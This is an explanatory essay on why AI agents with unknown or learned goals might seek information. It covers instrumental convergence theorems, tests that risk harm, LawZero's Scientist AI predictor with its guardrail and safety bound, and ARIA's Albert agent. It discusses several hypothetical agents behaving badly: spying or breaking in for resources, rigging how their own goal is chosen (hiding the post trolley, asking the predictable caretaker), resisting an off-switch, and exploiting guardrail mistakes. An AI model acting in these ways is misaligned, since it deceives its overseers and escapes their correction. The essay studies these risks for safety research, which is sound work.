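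Newer methods change what the agent protects. The mother-child paper first limits harm to the recipient of the agent's care, then lets the agent pursue other objectives only within that limit. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the comparison with doing nothing, but compares any score the designers choose instead of the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals. It also adjusts the strength of the penalty during use to control how often violations occur. Designers could include the owner's access to the vase in such a score, but only if they thought of it beforehand.

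## Whether most goals make an agent seek information, and when that is dangerous

A robot that will get its job on Monday benefits from knowing the building, whichever job it gets. Knowing more about its surroundings may also help an agent that already has a goal, almost whatever that goal is. If so, people could expect a capable AI to gather information even when they don't know its goal. To judge the danger, they would still need to know how much risk it would take, and how much harm it would do, to get that information.

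### The chess robot

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagined a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. More computing power would help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. He expected agents like this to explore in search of resources, and to acquire information "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors". He called such tendencies drives, meaning that an agent acts on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. The chess robot would therefore spy whenever that helped it win, because nothing in its goal counts against spying.

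The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom included better reasoning among these things, and for similar reasons he expected agents to value many kinds of information.

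Bostrom also described limits to this tendency to seek information. Information that will never change a decision is worth nothing to an agent that wants it only as a means. An agent with access to reliable experts may need little knowledge of its own, and one that has to spend time, effort or storage on knowledge may prefer to have less. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He was confident that an agent would put a very high value on improving its mind in at least one special case, where its goals are nearly unlimited and it could become the first superintelligence and shape the future.

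By this standard, a robot that will inspect boilers has reason to learn where the plant room is, but no reason to read the owner's letters unless they mention the boilers.

### What the theorems cover

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, proved a version of the argument for resources. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions. The agent chooses an action in each region at every step, and its resources determine which actions are available. Its total score is the sum of the scores it gives to each region's final state. The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives all of that region's states the same score.

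In their simplest example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants ones. It can burn a bit, destroying it to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Suppose the post room contains four zeros and the cleaner's cupboard contains 1, 0, 1, 1, the arrangement the cleaner wants. An agent that cares only about the post room and starts with no energy could burn two of the zeros there to flip the other two, ending with two ones. Instead, it burns all four bits in the cupboard, because that gives it enough energy to flip all four zeros in the post room.

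In general, the agent will take resources from a region it is indifferent to if doing so has no lasting downside and lets it achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could. Caring slightly about the region doesn't prevent this. Taking from the cupboard gains the agent two extra points, so it would still do so if the most it could lose there were one point.

These theorems don't establish that agents seek information, because the agent in the model is "more or less omniscient" and so has nothing to find out. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave agents with limited reasoning to future work, but suggest that such agents might want computing power or facts that are hard to compute.

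*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) does cover information. It measures an agent's power by the set of *lotteries* (probability distributions over final outcomes) the agent can choose from. Suppose an agent has to guess an unknown bit. If it guesses without looking, it has a 50 per cent chance of being right whatever it does. If it looks first, it can choose any probability of being right, from 0 to 100 per cent, so even an agent that wants to be wrong gains by looking. More generally, free information never removes a lottery from the set, because the agent can ignore the information, as in Good's theorem.

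Tarsney then considers an agent with a random goal. His method of drawing goals favours no outcome in advance, excludes no kind of goal and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. If one position offers all the lotteries that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the position with more lotteries. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger set, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

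Most real choices add some lotteries and remove others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank them all and still predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that is easy to please, valuing nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, picks the first option because its expected value is 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that is hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, picks the second because its expected value is 1/4 rather than 1/9.

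The same problem arises when an agent must choose between tests. Someone who doesn't know the agent's goal can predict that it will seek information when doing so has no downside, but often can't predict which test it will choose.

Tarsney also points out that one agent can gain power without another losing any. This is truer of information than of energy, because a robot can copy a floor plan without taking the original. Getting information can still be harmful, for example if the robot has to break open a locked drawer to reach the plan.

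### Useful to have, but not always worth getting

Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many goals, but not enough to justify the time it would take to earn the money. An AI whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to improve its mind first.

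Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what an agent can care about. Tarsney's argument about information assumes that looking changes nothing the agent values, while Gallow lets an agent have desires about anything it does, including whether it looked. In the bit example, looking never makes an agent worse off if it cares only about the bit and its guess. On Gallow's assumptions, the agent can have a different desire for each of the eight combinations of looking or not looking, the value of the bit and the guess. If each desire is drawn independently from the same bell curve, the agent will look first in about 58 per cent of cases, so these assumptions favour free information only slightly.

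They probably give too much weight to arbitrary desires about seeking information. Training is unlikely to give an AI a dislike of seeking information as strong as its desire to do its job, unless its developers work at it. Gallow's other warning seems more important in practice, because getting information usually takes time or resources.

In one of Gallow's examples, an agent that wants only paperclips gives some up to stay ignorant. A reliable predictor has already given the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would later hand one over, and nothing otherwise. The agent can now give up 90 paperclips to avoid being told the prediction. Suppose it always chooses the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen, as evidential decision theory recommends. If it knows the prediction, it will keep the one paperclip, because handing it over is no longer evidence that it received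 the 100. The predictor will have foreseen this, so the agent ends up with nothing. If it doesn't know the prediction, handing over a paperclip is evidence that it has already received 100, so it hands one over and ends up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9.

If the agent could commit beforehand to handing over the paperclip, it would not need to pay to stay ignorant and would end up with 99. Bostrom had noted that the usual calculation of the value of information assumes that other agents can't see into the agent's mind. This assumption may well fail for an AI, because developers can inspect and test its program.

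Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that something would help agents achieve their goals, that they would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to a catastrophic degree. For information, the first claim is usually true, and the second is plausible when information is easy to get. The third depends on what else the agent values. Thorstad could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

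Even an agent with no such scruples may have a better option than a harmful one. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, illustrates this with a traveller who could get to San Francisco on a $20,000 plane ticket or a $400 one. Similarly, a robot that needs the boiler's service history could force open a filing cabinet, but asking the caretaker would usually be quicker.

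### Curiosity and calculation

People often investigate things because they enjoy it, but an AI could do the same work without the enjoyment. Arbital compares this to plane passengers, who buy tickets to get somewhere, not because they have a drive to buy tickets. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can likewise seek out facts because it calculates that knowing them will lead to more paperclips.

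Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop this distinction in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. They think a superintelligence would most likely calculate the value of information, and they do not expect it to have anything like human curiosity.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the objection that some discoveries are useful in ways nobody could have calculated, as when someone digs up an odd patch of ground just to see what is there and finds treasure. They argue that people have an instinct to explore because investigating certain kinds of oddity has proved useful in the past, and that an AI could learn the same lesson from past cases. It might decide always to investigate a squawking noise in the bathroom, but to dig up discoloured ground only when digging takes little effort. It could also correct the instinct's mistakes, which often lead students to find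 the mathematics of lightning duller than stories about Thor, although the mathematics is far more useful.

They also doubt that an AI without curiosity would choose to acquire it. For such an AI, acquiring curiosity would be like a person taking a pill that makes opening car doors delightful. The pill wouldn't make the person better at buying groceries, and if they became addicted, they might never get to the shop.

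However, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information. Arbital suggests that human curiosity arose similarly, because our ancestors learned by reinforcement long before they could plan. This exception may matter for a robot that is rewarded for exploring during its first week, since Brown and Young's maze agents kept their early preferences through later training.

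The two kinds of agent behave differently once they know enough for their goal. In the two-bit world introduced earlier, goal X rewards a correct guess of the first bit. Test A reveals that bit and test B reveals the second. An agent with goal X that calculates the value of information would sacrifice up to 0.5 points for A and nothing for B. If it also valued information for its own sake, at 0.1 points a bit, it would sacrifice up to 0.6 points for A and 0.1 for B. It would keep giving up as much as 0.1 points for each new bit, whatever the bit was about.

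But calculating the value of more information doesn't always make an agent stop seeking it. Bostrom describes an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips and keeps checking its count after making them. Suppose it is 1 per cent unsure of its count, and each recount would catch nine out of ten mistakes. Its doubt falls to about 0.1 per cent after one recount and 0.01 per cent after two. Each recount is worth less than the last but still worth something, so the agent will recount forever if recounting has no downside for it. It may even acquire more resources for checking.

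An agent that eventually stops exploring may have explored a great deal first. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that has a billion galaxies and wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It uses up one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then makes the best one forever. Anyone living in that galaxy would lose everything, even though the search used only a tiny share of the agent's resources.

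### A test that may disable the agent

How much risk an agent will take for information depends on what else it could do. One more test in the two-bit world illustrates this. The payoffs are invented, so only the comparisons between cases matter.

The agent is equally likely to be given goal X or goal Y, which rewards a correct guess of the second bit. It can run one test. Test D reveals both bits, but with probability p it disables the agent, which then scores 0. Good's theorem doesn't cover tests that can disable the agent.

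An agent that runs D expects to score 1 − p under either goal. If D is the only test, the alternative is a blind guess, which scores 0.5 on average, so the agent runs D whenever p is below 50 per cent. If test A is also available, the agent can run it to score 1 under X and 0.5 under Y, an average of 0.75, so it runs D only if p is below 25 per cent.

If the agent knows that its goal is X, test A guarantees it a score of 1, so it never accepts risk from D. It also accepts no risk from D if it can wait for its goal before testing and both A and B will still be available, because it will then run whichever test its goal requires.

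| Situation | Expected score without D | Risk accepted from D |
|---|---|---|
| No other test | 0.5 | Below 50% |
| Test A available, goal unknown | 0.75 | Below 25% |
| Test A available, goal X known | 1 | None |
| Agent can wait, then run A or B | 1 | None |
| Test A available, goal unknown, damage falls on others | 0.75 | Any |

Not knowing its goal can therefore make an agent more reckless, because D is the only test that prepares it for both goals. If it is 90 per cent sure that the goal will be X, test A alone has an expected score of 0.95, so the agent runs D only if the risk p is below 5 per cent. The problem disappears if the agent can wait without losing points. If it would lose points by waiting, it compares that loss with the risk. With a loss of 0.1, it would rather run D immediately if p is below 10 per cent.

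These thresholds depend heavily on the agent being limited to one test. If it could run both A and B, it would never need D. They also assume that the agent has nothing else to lose. If it also expected to do nine other jobs later, each worth one point and none requiring either bit, being disabled would cost it those points too, and with test A available it would accept only a risk below 2.5 per cent. The thresholds also require the agent to know p. An agent that wrongly thinks D is harmless will run it if its goal is unknown and it can't wait, and otherwise has no reason to avoid it.

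### When the damage falls on others

Now suppose D never harms the agent but injures a cleaner with probability p. If none of the goals the agent might be given counts the injury, D is worth 1 to the agent whatever p is, while A is still worth 0.75. An agent that doesn't know its goal therefore runs D even if the injury is certain.

Knowing the goal or being able to wait no longer reliably protects the cleaner. Tests A and D both give an agent with goal X a score of 1, so it has no reason to prefer one over the other. If A takes a minute longer and the goal rewards speed, the agent will run D. In *Instrumental Convergence*, on the same website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the threat from superintelligence as indifference rather than malice.

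Thorstad quotes a more extreme example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In it, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read the medical literature and generated millions of compounds to test. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because this is the fastest way to run the trials. The trials provide useful information that the people who asked for a cure also want, but the goal they gave the system left out the harm to the people in its experiments.

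Thorstad doubts that a capable AI would interpret its instructions so crudely. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that a language model can fill in what a badly written goal leaves out. But the model was answering a question about an obviously monstrous plan, and had no experiment to run. An agent doing a task may encounter less obvious harms without anyone asking it about them first.

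An agent that doesn't know its goal may protect other people if it thinks the goal might include their welfare. Suppose it sees a 10 per cent chance that its goal will count an injury as a loss of 20 points. Running D then has an expected loss of 2p points, and the agent prefers it to A only if p is below 12.5 per cent. If the injury counts as a loss of 200 points, the threshold falls to 1.25 per cent. The cleaner's safety therefore depends on which goals the agent thinks it might be given.

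If the owner sets a safety constraint of at most one expected injury per thousand tests, the agent may not run D when p is above 0.1 per cent, however much it would learn and whatever goal it expects.

### Steering what the goal turns out to be

An agent that waits for its goal may also be able to influence which goal it gets. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it. Such an agent may manipulate the learning process, refuse to learn, or "learn" things it already knows. It may also make decisions that are worse than an available alternative under every reward function it could end up with.

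The office robot could do all of these. Suppose its job will be whatever the first person it asks tells it to do. It would score 1 at inspecting boilers and 0.6 at delivering the post. The owner is equally likely to choose either job, while the caretaker always says boilers. The robot expects a score of 0.8 if it asks the owner and 1 if it asks the caretaker, so it asks the caretaker, even though it already knows what he will say.

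The robot would do this even if finding the caretaker took a detour that lowered its score by 0.1 under either job, because 0.9 is still more than 0.8. Yet going straight to the boilers without asking anyone would have scored 0.1 more under either job. If the robot already had the boiler job provisionally, it would avoid the owner altogether, since her answer could only lower its score.

Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that a learning process should meet. One is that it should be *unriggable*, meaning that the agent can't steer it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. For the robot, the probability of ending up with the boiler job would have to be the same whatever the robot does. That probability is 1/2 if the robot asks the owner and 1 if it asks the caretaker, so the process is riggable.

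A process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent learns its reward function by learning facts about its environment. For example, the owner could define the robot's job as whichever one she has already decided on. The caretaker says "boilers" whatever she has decided, so his answer would leave the robot thinking the two jobs equally likely. If doing the wrong job scores 0, the robot's best choice after asking him would be to inspect the boilers, with an expected score of 0.5. Asking the owner would still be worth 0.8, so the robot would ask her.

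Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because an agent reasoning by Bayes' rule can't expect evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction. If it did, it should have changed them already. They also prove the converse when the set of possible environments is large enough.

With only a few environments, a learning process can meet one of the two conditions but not the other. Suppose the owner has written one of the two jobs on a card, each with probability one half, and the robot can reverse the meaning of the card before reading it. Reversing it doesn't change the probability of either job, so the robot can't use it to make the easier job more likely. But if the robot reverses the card, it will do the job she did not choose.

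The agent must also be unable to influence the fact that defines its goal. If the robot's job is whatever its owner wants on Monday, the robot can hide the post trolley over the weekend so that she chooses boilers. If the job is whatever she wanted on Friday, the robot can't change it, but the owner can't change it either if she has a better idea on Sunday.

Even when the robot can't change the answer, it may have a reason to find it out early. In the two-bit world, an agent that must choose test A or test B before it learns its goal expects to score 0.75. It would score 1 if it knew the goal, so finding out first raises its expected score by 0.25. The office robot could have a similar reason to read the owner's letters, in case they mention which job she has chosen. She can remove that reason by telling the robot as soon as she decides.

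## A predictor that learns without choosing its data

Much of the danger in the earlier cases arises because the learner decides what to observe. A robot that picks its own tests may break a vase or read its owner's letters to learn something. Yoshua Bengio proposes to take this decision away from the learner. His *Scientist AI* would estimate how likely statements are to be true, using data that others have collected. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to build it.

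Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argued that an agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances (actions it can take) to be dangerous. They wanted to keep the intelligence, remove the goals and limit the actions to answering questions with probabilities. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned this into a formal argument about one component, the *predictor*. Ordinary program code, which they call the scaffold, sends questions to the predictor and controls how the answers are used.

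In the office, the predictor would read floor plans, maintenance logs and sensor records instead of driving around for a week. If the owner asked whether the plant-room door locks behind people, it would give her a probability.

### Recording who claimed what

Ordinary language models learn to continue text that people wrote, so they can pick up the writers' mistakes and aims along with their knowledge. LawZero's remedy is to label the text before training. Most of it becomes a *communication act*, a record that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. Only direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of computer programs count as facts. For example, a Flat Earth Society web page claiming that the Earth is flat becomes a true record that the society made this false claim.

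The predictor then learns to explain the records. A second trained component, the Explainer, generates possible causes for each record, which must include the truth of the claim. Suppose the caretaker wrote that the plant-room door locks behind people, and the predictor's prior probability for this claim was 0.5. It estimates a probability of 0.8 that he would write the note if the claim were true, and 0.1 if it were false, perhaps because he confused two doors. Given the note, the probability that the door locks is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05), or about 0.89. If nine colleagues copied his note, this figure should barely change, because copying explains their notes whether or not the door locks.

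The labels also let people ask about the door itself rather than what a caretaker would probably write about it. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling must achieve but do not give an algorithm for it.

### A fixed dataset and a single right answer

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(statement) = P₀(statement | Dₙ),

where Dₙ is a fixed set of n records and P₀ is a prior that favours short causal explanations. The training loss is zero only if every answer the predictor gives equals the posterior. More computing power should bring the answers closer to this target, while more data would change the target. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because it depends only on the prior and the data, and not on what anyone will do with the answer. It can still be wrong if the data are misleading or incomplete.

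Releasing a prediction can change the outcome. If the predictor forecasts a long queue for the lift, people may take the stairs. The predictor therefore has to estimate how likely an outcome is given a particular announcement, such as the chance of a queue if the system announces a probability of 0.7. The scaffold searches for an announcement that would still be accurate after people had reacted to it. Sometimes there are several, and the scaffold must choose between them using explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm.

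The central rule is that training must be *consequence-invariant*. Developers may train the predictor to forecast the effects of its answers, but they may not reward, penalise or select it because of those effects. This rules out reinforcement learning on the results of its predictions, as well as saving several versions during training and keeping the one that worked best in use. If people later observe a prediction's effects, they may add those observations to the dataset for a future training run, but not for the current one.

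The formal version of the rule requires training to treat equally likely futures alike. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the forecast influences the move. Any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent comes true, so a predictor could steer the number without being wrong. A consequence-invariant predictor that favours upward moves at −3 must favour downward moves equally at 3, so it cannot push the number towards 5 from both places. It could still push the number towards 0, because that pattern is symmetrical. The rule therefore prevents steering only towards outcomes that have an equally likely mirror image.

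### Why steering the next dataset earns nothing

Suppose the predictor gave a probability of 0.5 for the door instead of 0.89. The owner might then send someone to check, and the next dataset would contain the answer. An information-seeking agent could gain about 0.5 bits from the check, so it might have a reason to exaggerate its uncertainty. The predictor's training gives it no such reason. With the usual logarithmic loss, answering 0.5 adds about 0.5 bits to the loss, and the check cannot reduce that loss because its result is not in the current dataset.

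This argument covers a single training run. If developers train ten predictors over several years and keep building on whichever led to the most useful new data, they are again selecting for downstream effects, only more slowly. To keep the rule's benefit, they would also have to apply it when choosing which predictor to build on.

The predictor could also steer without being rewarded for it. Training may stop before the loss reaches zero, and the remaining errors might happen to serve a harmful end. The safety bound is about how likely that is.

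### The safety bound

People first specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A *guardrail* then uses the predictor to estimate how much each answer would raise the log-odds of that event compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the rise reaches a threshold. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the log-odds by more than a chosen limit over the whole period of use. With a limit of 0.1, a risk of 1 in 1,000 could rise to about 1.1 in 1,000. They calculate these risks using the posterior because nobody knows the true probabilities.

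The theorem is

νₜ(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The left side is the probability that the predictor is dangerous after t steps of training. If we sort all the predictors that random initialisation could produce into narrow bands by training loss, R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction of any band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

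The proof takes a few lines because C_bad is defined as whatever factor makes the inequality hold within each band. The bound is reassuring only if both factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and it might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users for the chatbot to seriously harm them all. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10^(−20,000).

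The theorem does not assume independence, and real errors may be far from independent. A single misconception, such as the belief that agreeing with a distressed person is always harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If one predictor in a hundred had this misconception, the dangerous fraction would be about one in a hundred. Whether the true fraction is closer to one in a hundred or to 10^(−20,000) is an empirical question.

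They expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, if the features that make a predictor easy to reach also tend to make it dangerous. They propose training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't establish it. The loss bands that matter most are the hardest to sample, since almost no randomly initialised network has a loss as low as a trained one.

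Anyone who doubts the claims about the two factors can fall back on a simpler argument. With unlimited computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so using it becomes as safe as using the posterior itself behind the guardrail. The posterior must still be safe over the whole period of use, which the guardrail alone does not ensure. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects added up, the odds of harm would rise about 22,000-fold, even though the guardrail might have passed every answer.

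### What the bound leaves out

The paper deals only with a predictor that develops harmful aims of its own. It does not cover people who misuse honest answers, agents that developers build on top of the predictor, interactions between several predictors, adversarial questions, or deliberate tampering with the prior or the data. The predictor might also contain information that it can't express in words, a problem Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved.

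For an AI that learns before its goal is known, the most relevant omission is unintended harm caused by ignorance. If no record mentions that the floor beside the stairwell is slippery, the posterior may be badly wrong about how safe it is to drive there. Training on the same records for longer won't help. The proof that the predictor eventually becomes accurate assumes that the dataset becomes increasingly informative about how the world works, so someone other than the predictor has to explore.

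*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview, describes two theories that fit all past observations equally well. Scientist AI averages their predictions and has no drive to find out which is right. This removes a robot's motive for dangerous experiments, but any question its owner can't answer from her records stays open until somebody investigates.

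### How Scientist AI would propose experiments

The 2025 paper describes a research cycle in which the AI proposes experiments, people carry out or simulate them, and the results go into the next dataset. A separate neural network, the *experiment generator*, proposes the experiments. The more information an experiment is expected to provide about the competing theories, the more often the network suggests it.

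Calculating that information exactly would require going through every theory and every possible result, so Bengio and colleagues plan to train another network to estimate it from imaginary experiments. The system picks a candidate experiment, samples a theory from the posterior, and samples a result that the theory makes plausible. It then computes

log₂ [P(result | theory, experiment) / P(result | experiment)].

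The average of this quantity over many samples is the expected information gain.

Suppose a room is cold because of either a broken pump or a closed valve, and both are equally likely. Someone could listen to the pump, which would be silent 90 per cent of the time if it were broken and 10 per cent of the time if the valve were closed. If the sampled theory is a broken pump, the formula gives log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, when the sampled result is silence, and −2.32 bits when it is humming. The weighted average is 0.53 bits. The generator can learn to propose this test from imagined results alone, before anyone listens to the pump.

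### Whether information gain brings the old incentives back

Like an information-seeking agent, the generator ignores the damage an experiment would do, so it might propose dropping the vase. In the 2025 paper's design, the guardrail therefore checks the proposals for danger and ethical problems.

It has less reason than such an agent to protect itself, at least if it scores one experiment at a time. Keeping the owner away from the off-switch provides no information about the pump, so it doesn't raise the score of the pump test. The system would have more reason to protect itself if developers scored whole research programmes, because a programme that began by disabling the switch would be more likely to run to the end. Developers who want better long-term research plans would be tempted to score whole programmes.

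In the 2025 design, the scores come from results imagined by the system's own model, so the generator gets no reward for what happens in the laboratory. It may still learn to exploit mistakes in the model by proposing experiments that only look informative. If developers instead rewarded it for how much the predictor learned from the real results, it would be a reinforcement learning agent with an incentive to influence those results.

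In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that an AI designing experiments might tamper with the sources of its information gain. They suggested excluding such tampering from the experiments it may consider, and having it reason about an imaginary world that its own computations cannot affect. This should help keep the AI from altering its own code or records, but it does less to prevent experiments that are intrusive in ordinary ways, such as reading the owner's letters. To prevent those, someone has to limit the questions the generator may try to answer, or forbid intrusive methods.

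The incentives therefore return in part, but in the generator rather than the predictor. This separation is valuable as long as developers don't train the predictor on the generator's success. Bengio and colleagues gave a similar warning about tools in 2026. The scaffold may search databases or run simulations to answer a question better, but training the predictor on feedback from its own interactions would bring back the pressure that the design is meant to remove.

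### When people or separate code choose

People who choose the experiments can apply knowledge that nobody wrote down. For example, the vase's owner may refuse to let it be dropped because it belonged to her grandmother. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) proposes this kind of division of labour. Scientists choose which experiments to pursue, while the AI reviews hypotheses against the results and records the hypothesis behind each result.

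How much this protects depends on how much of the choosing people do. If the generator considers a million experiments and shows a scientist the top three, it has already made most of the decision. People also miss things. They may keep testing their favourite theory, and the predictor can direct them elsewhere only by honestly reporting what it is unsure about.

The owner could choose tests faster by using a separate program that picks the most informative test among those with a predicted injury risk below one in 10,000. She could read and change this rule, which she can't do with a goal inside a neural network. But reading the rule wouldn't tell her which tests the program will pick. The program would also behave like an information-seeking agent if it repeatedly picked and ran the most informative test that meets the risk limit. Bengio and colleagues accept that the complete system may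 be an agent even if the predictor is not.

The guardrail also hinders exploration where it would be most useful. Suppose an unlabelled valve is equally likely to lead to an empty pipe or to release steam on whoever opens it. Opening it would provide one bit of information and carry a 50 per cent risk of a burn. An honest predictor gives that probability, so the guardrail blocks the test and nobody learns where the valve leads. SWEET's robot has the same difficulty with actions it has rarely tried, and makes progress by learning from safer ones first. Here, somebody could look for the building's plumbing diagram. However, the guardrail measures harm relative to doing nothing, so it doesn't account for emergencies in which leaving the valve shut is more dangerous than opening it.

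### Objections and replies

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that actively seeking information is usually the best way to do science, so laboratories that let their AI explore will stay ahead. It adds that working out what causes what requires either taking actions or making causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes come before effects and that people usually use causal language correctly. The post's author answered that a system relying on these would only index human knowledge and not be a scientist.

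The point about causation is right, but the learner doesn't have to run experiments itself. Suppose the maintenance log shows that the lift is slow on days when the heating is on. The heating may be drawing too much power, or more people may take the lift in cold weather. If an engineer once turned the heating off on randomly chosen days and recorded the lift's speed, the predictor can learn from those records whether the heating slows the lift. The objection still holds where nobody has run such an experiment.

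LawZero responds to the worry about falling behind by saying that the scaffold or people can gather information while the predictor stays passive. Bengio also expects training to cost about as much as it does for current models, because only the objective and the presentation of the data differ. But waiting for people to approve and perform each experiment would still slow research down.

The same post objects that an AI that only answers questions could also be dangerous. If asked how to cure cancer, it might describe steps that include building an AI agent. A related criticism is that anyone could turn the predictor into an agent by asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then taking it. When Wiblin raised this in an interview for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, Bengio said he intends to build an agent in roughly this way. He would train the part that proposes actions together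 with the guardrail, so this part doesn't learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. He would also have the system reject actions when it rates its own estimate of the harm as unreliable. The published theorem does not cover this agent.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* questions whether a powerful hypothesis generator could be unaware of its own situation, as the 2025 paper claimed. Such a system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and mismatches between its model and reality could have the same effect as persistent goals. LawZero partly accepts this in its later work, since the 2026 predictor has to forecast the effects of its own answers. The safety case for that predictor relies instead on it keeping no memory between questions and on harmful patterns of error being rare.

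*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* focuses on an assumption behind an earlier bound by Bengio and others, that the true explanation of the world is among those the system considers. The 2026 argument for accuracy still depends on this assumption. Bengio and colleagues defend it by arguing that natural language, mathematics and computer code can together express every known scientific theory. But a finite system can examine only a few of the theories it could express, and if it misses the right one, it may be confident in a wrong answer and treat an experiment as unnecessary.

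### What LawZero has built and tested

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety argument, presents it as a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. LawZero has not yet published a test of a complete Scientist AI. The one experimental study it lists beside its theoretical work concerns existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. When researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed a sentence, the model could detect the disturbance and could often identify the sentence perfectly. The study bears on whether a model might notice that it is in training, but it does not test the predictor or the bound.

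Some of the components are also at an early stage. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that their preferred method of sampling theories had been tried only on short theories in narrow fields. Fornasiere and colleagues describe answering questions about hypothetical predictions accurately as an open problem. In the April interview, Bengio said that "probably the math doesn't apply" to the first rough versions, because they won't meet all its conditions. One likely reason is that LawZero may start by fine-tuning existing language models, whereas the theory calls for a predictor trained from scratch on labelled data.

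According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI will first serve as a guardrail for other companies' AI systems, blocking actions it rates as too risky. It can do this without proposing its own experiments.

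## What present AI agents do when told to find things out

LawZero is still building its predictor, but other organisations already run AI agents that choose and carry out experiments. ARIA, a British research funding agency, built one called Albert to test whether language models can discover laws they could not have read about. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes how Albert performed in five virtual worlds with invented laws.

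### Albert's five worlds

The worlds imitate chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and a system of causes and effects. Each has about five hidden rules, which differ from those of real science so that a model can't rely on what it learned in training. Albert has three to six virtual instruments in each world and divides the work between five roles. An Explorer first uses the instruments to collect initial observations. A Theorist then proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with an experiment for each. A Director picks the most useful hypothesis to test, a Technician runs the experiment without changing the plan, and the cycle repeats. When the records grow too long for the model to read at once, a Chronicler condenses them. The Director ends the run when it thinks it has found all the rules, or after 24 hours.

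Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and kept only the best run. Other language models counted how many rules the final theory got exactly right, and people checked many of the results.

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | All but one | All |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, genetics, physics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

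If each of the five worlds had exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found at most 16. Both did much better than models released six months earlier.

Keeping the best of three runs makes the models look more reliable than they are. Suppose a model finds all five rules in a third of its runs and two in the rest. It averages three rules per run, but the best of three runs averages about 4.1. Adding false rules to a theory also doesn't lower a model's score, so the scores don't show whether it knows what it has failed to find out. Nothing in these worlds can break or get hurt, so Albert tests how well agents search but not whether they avoid doing damage.

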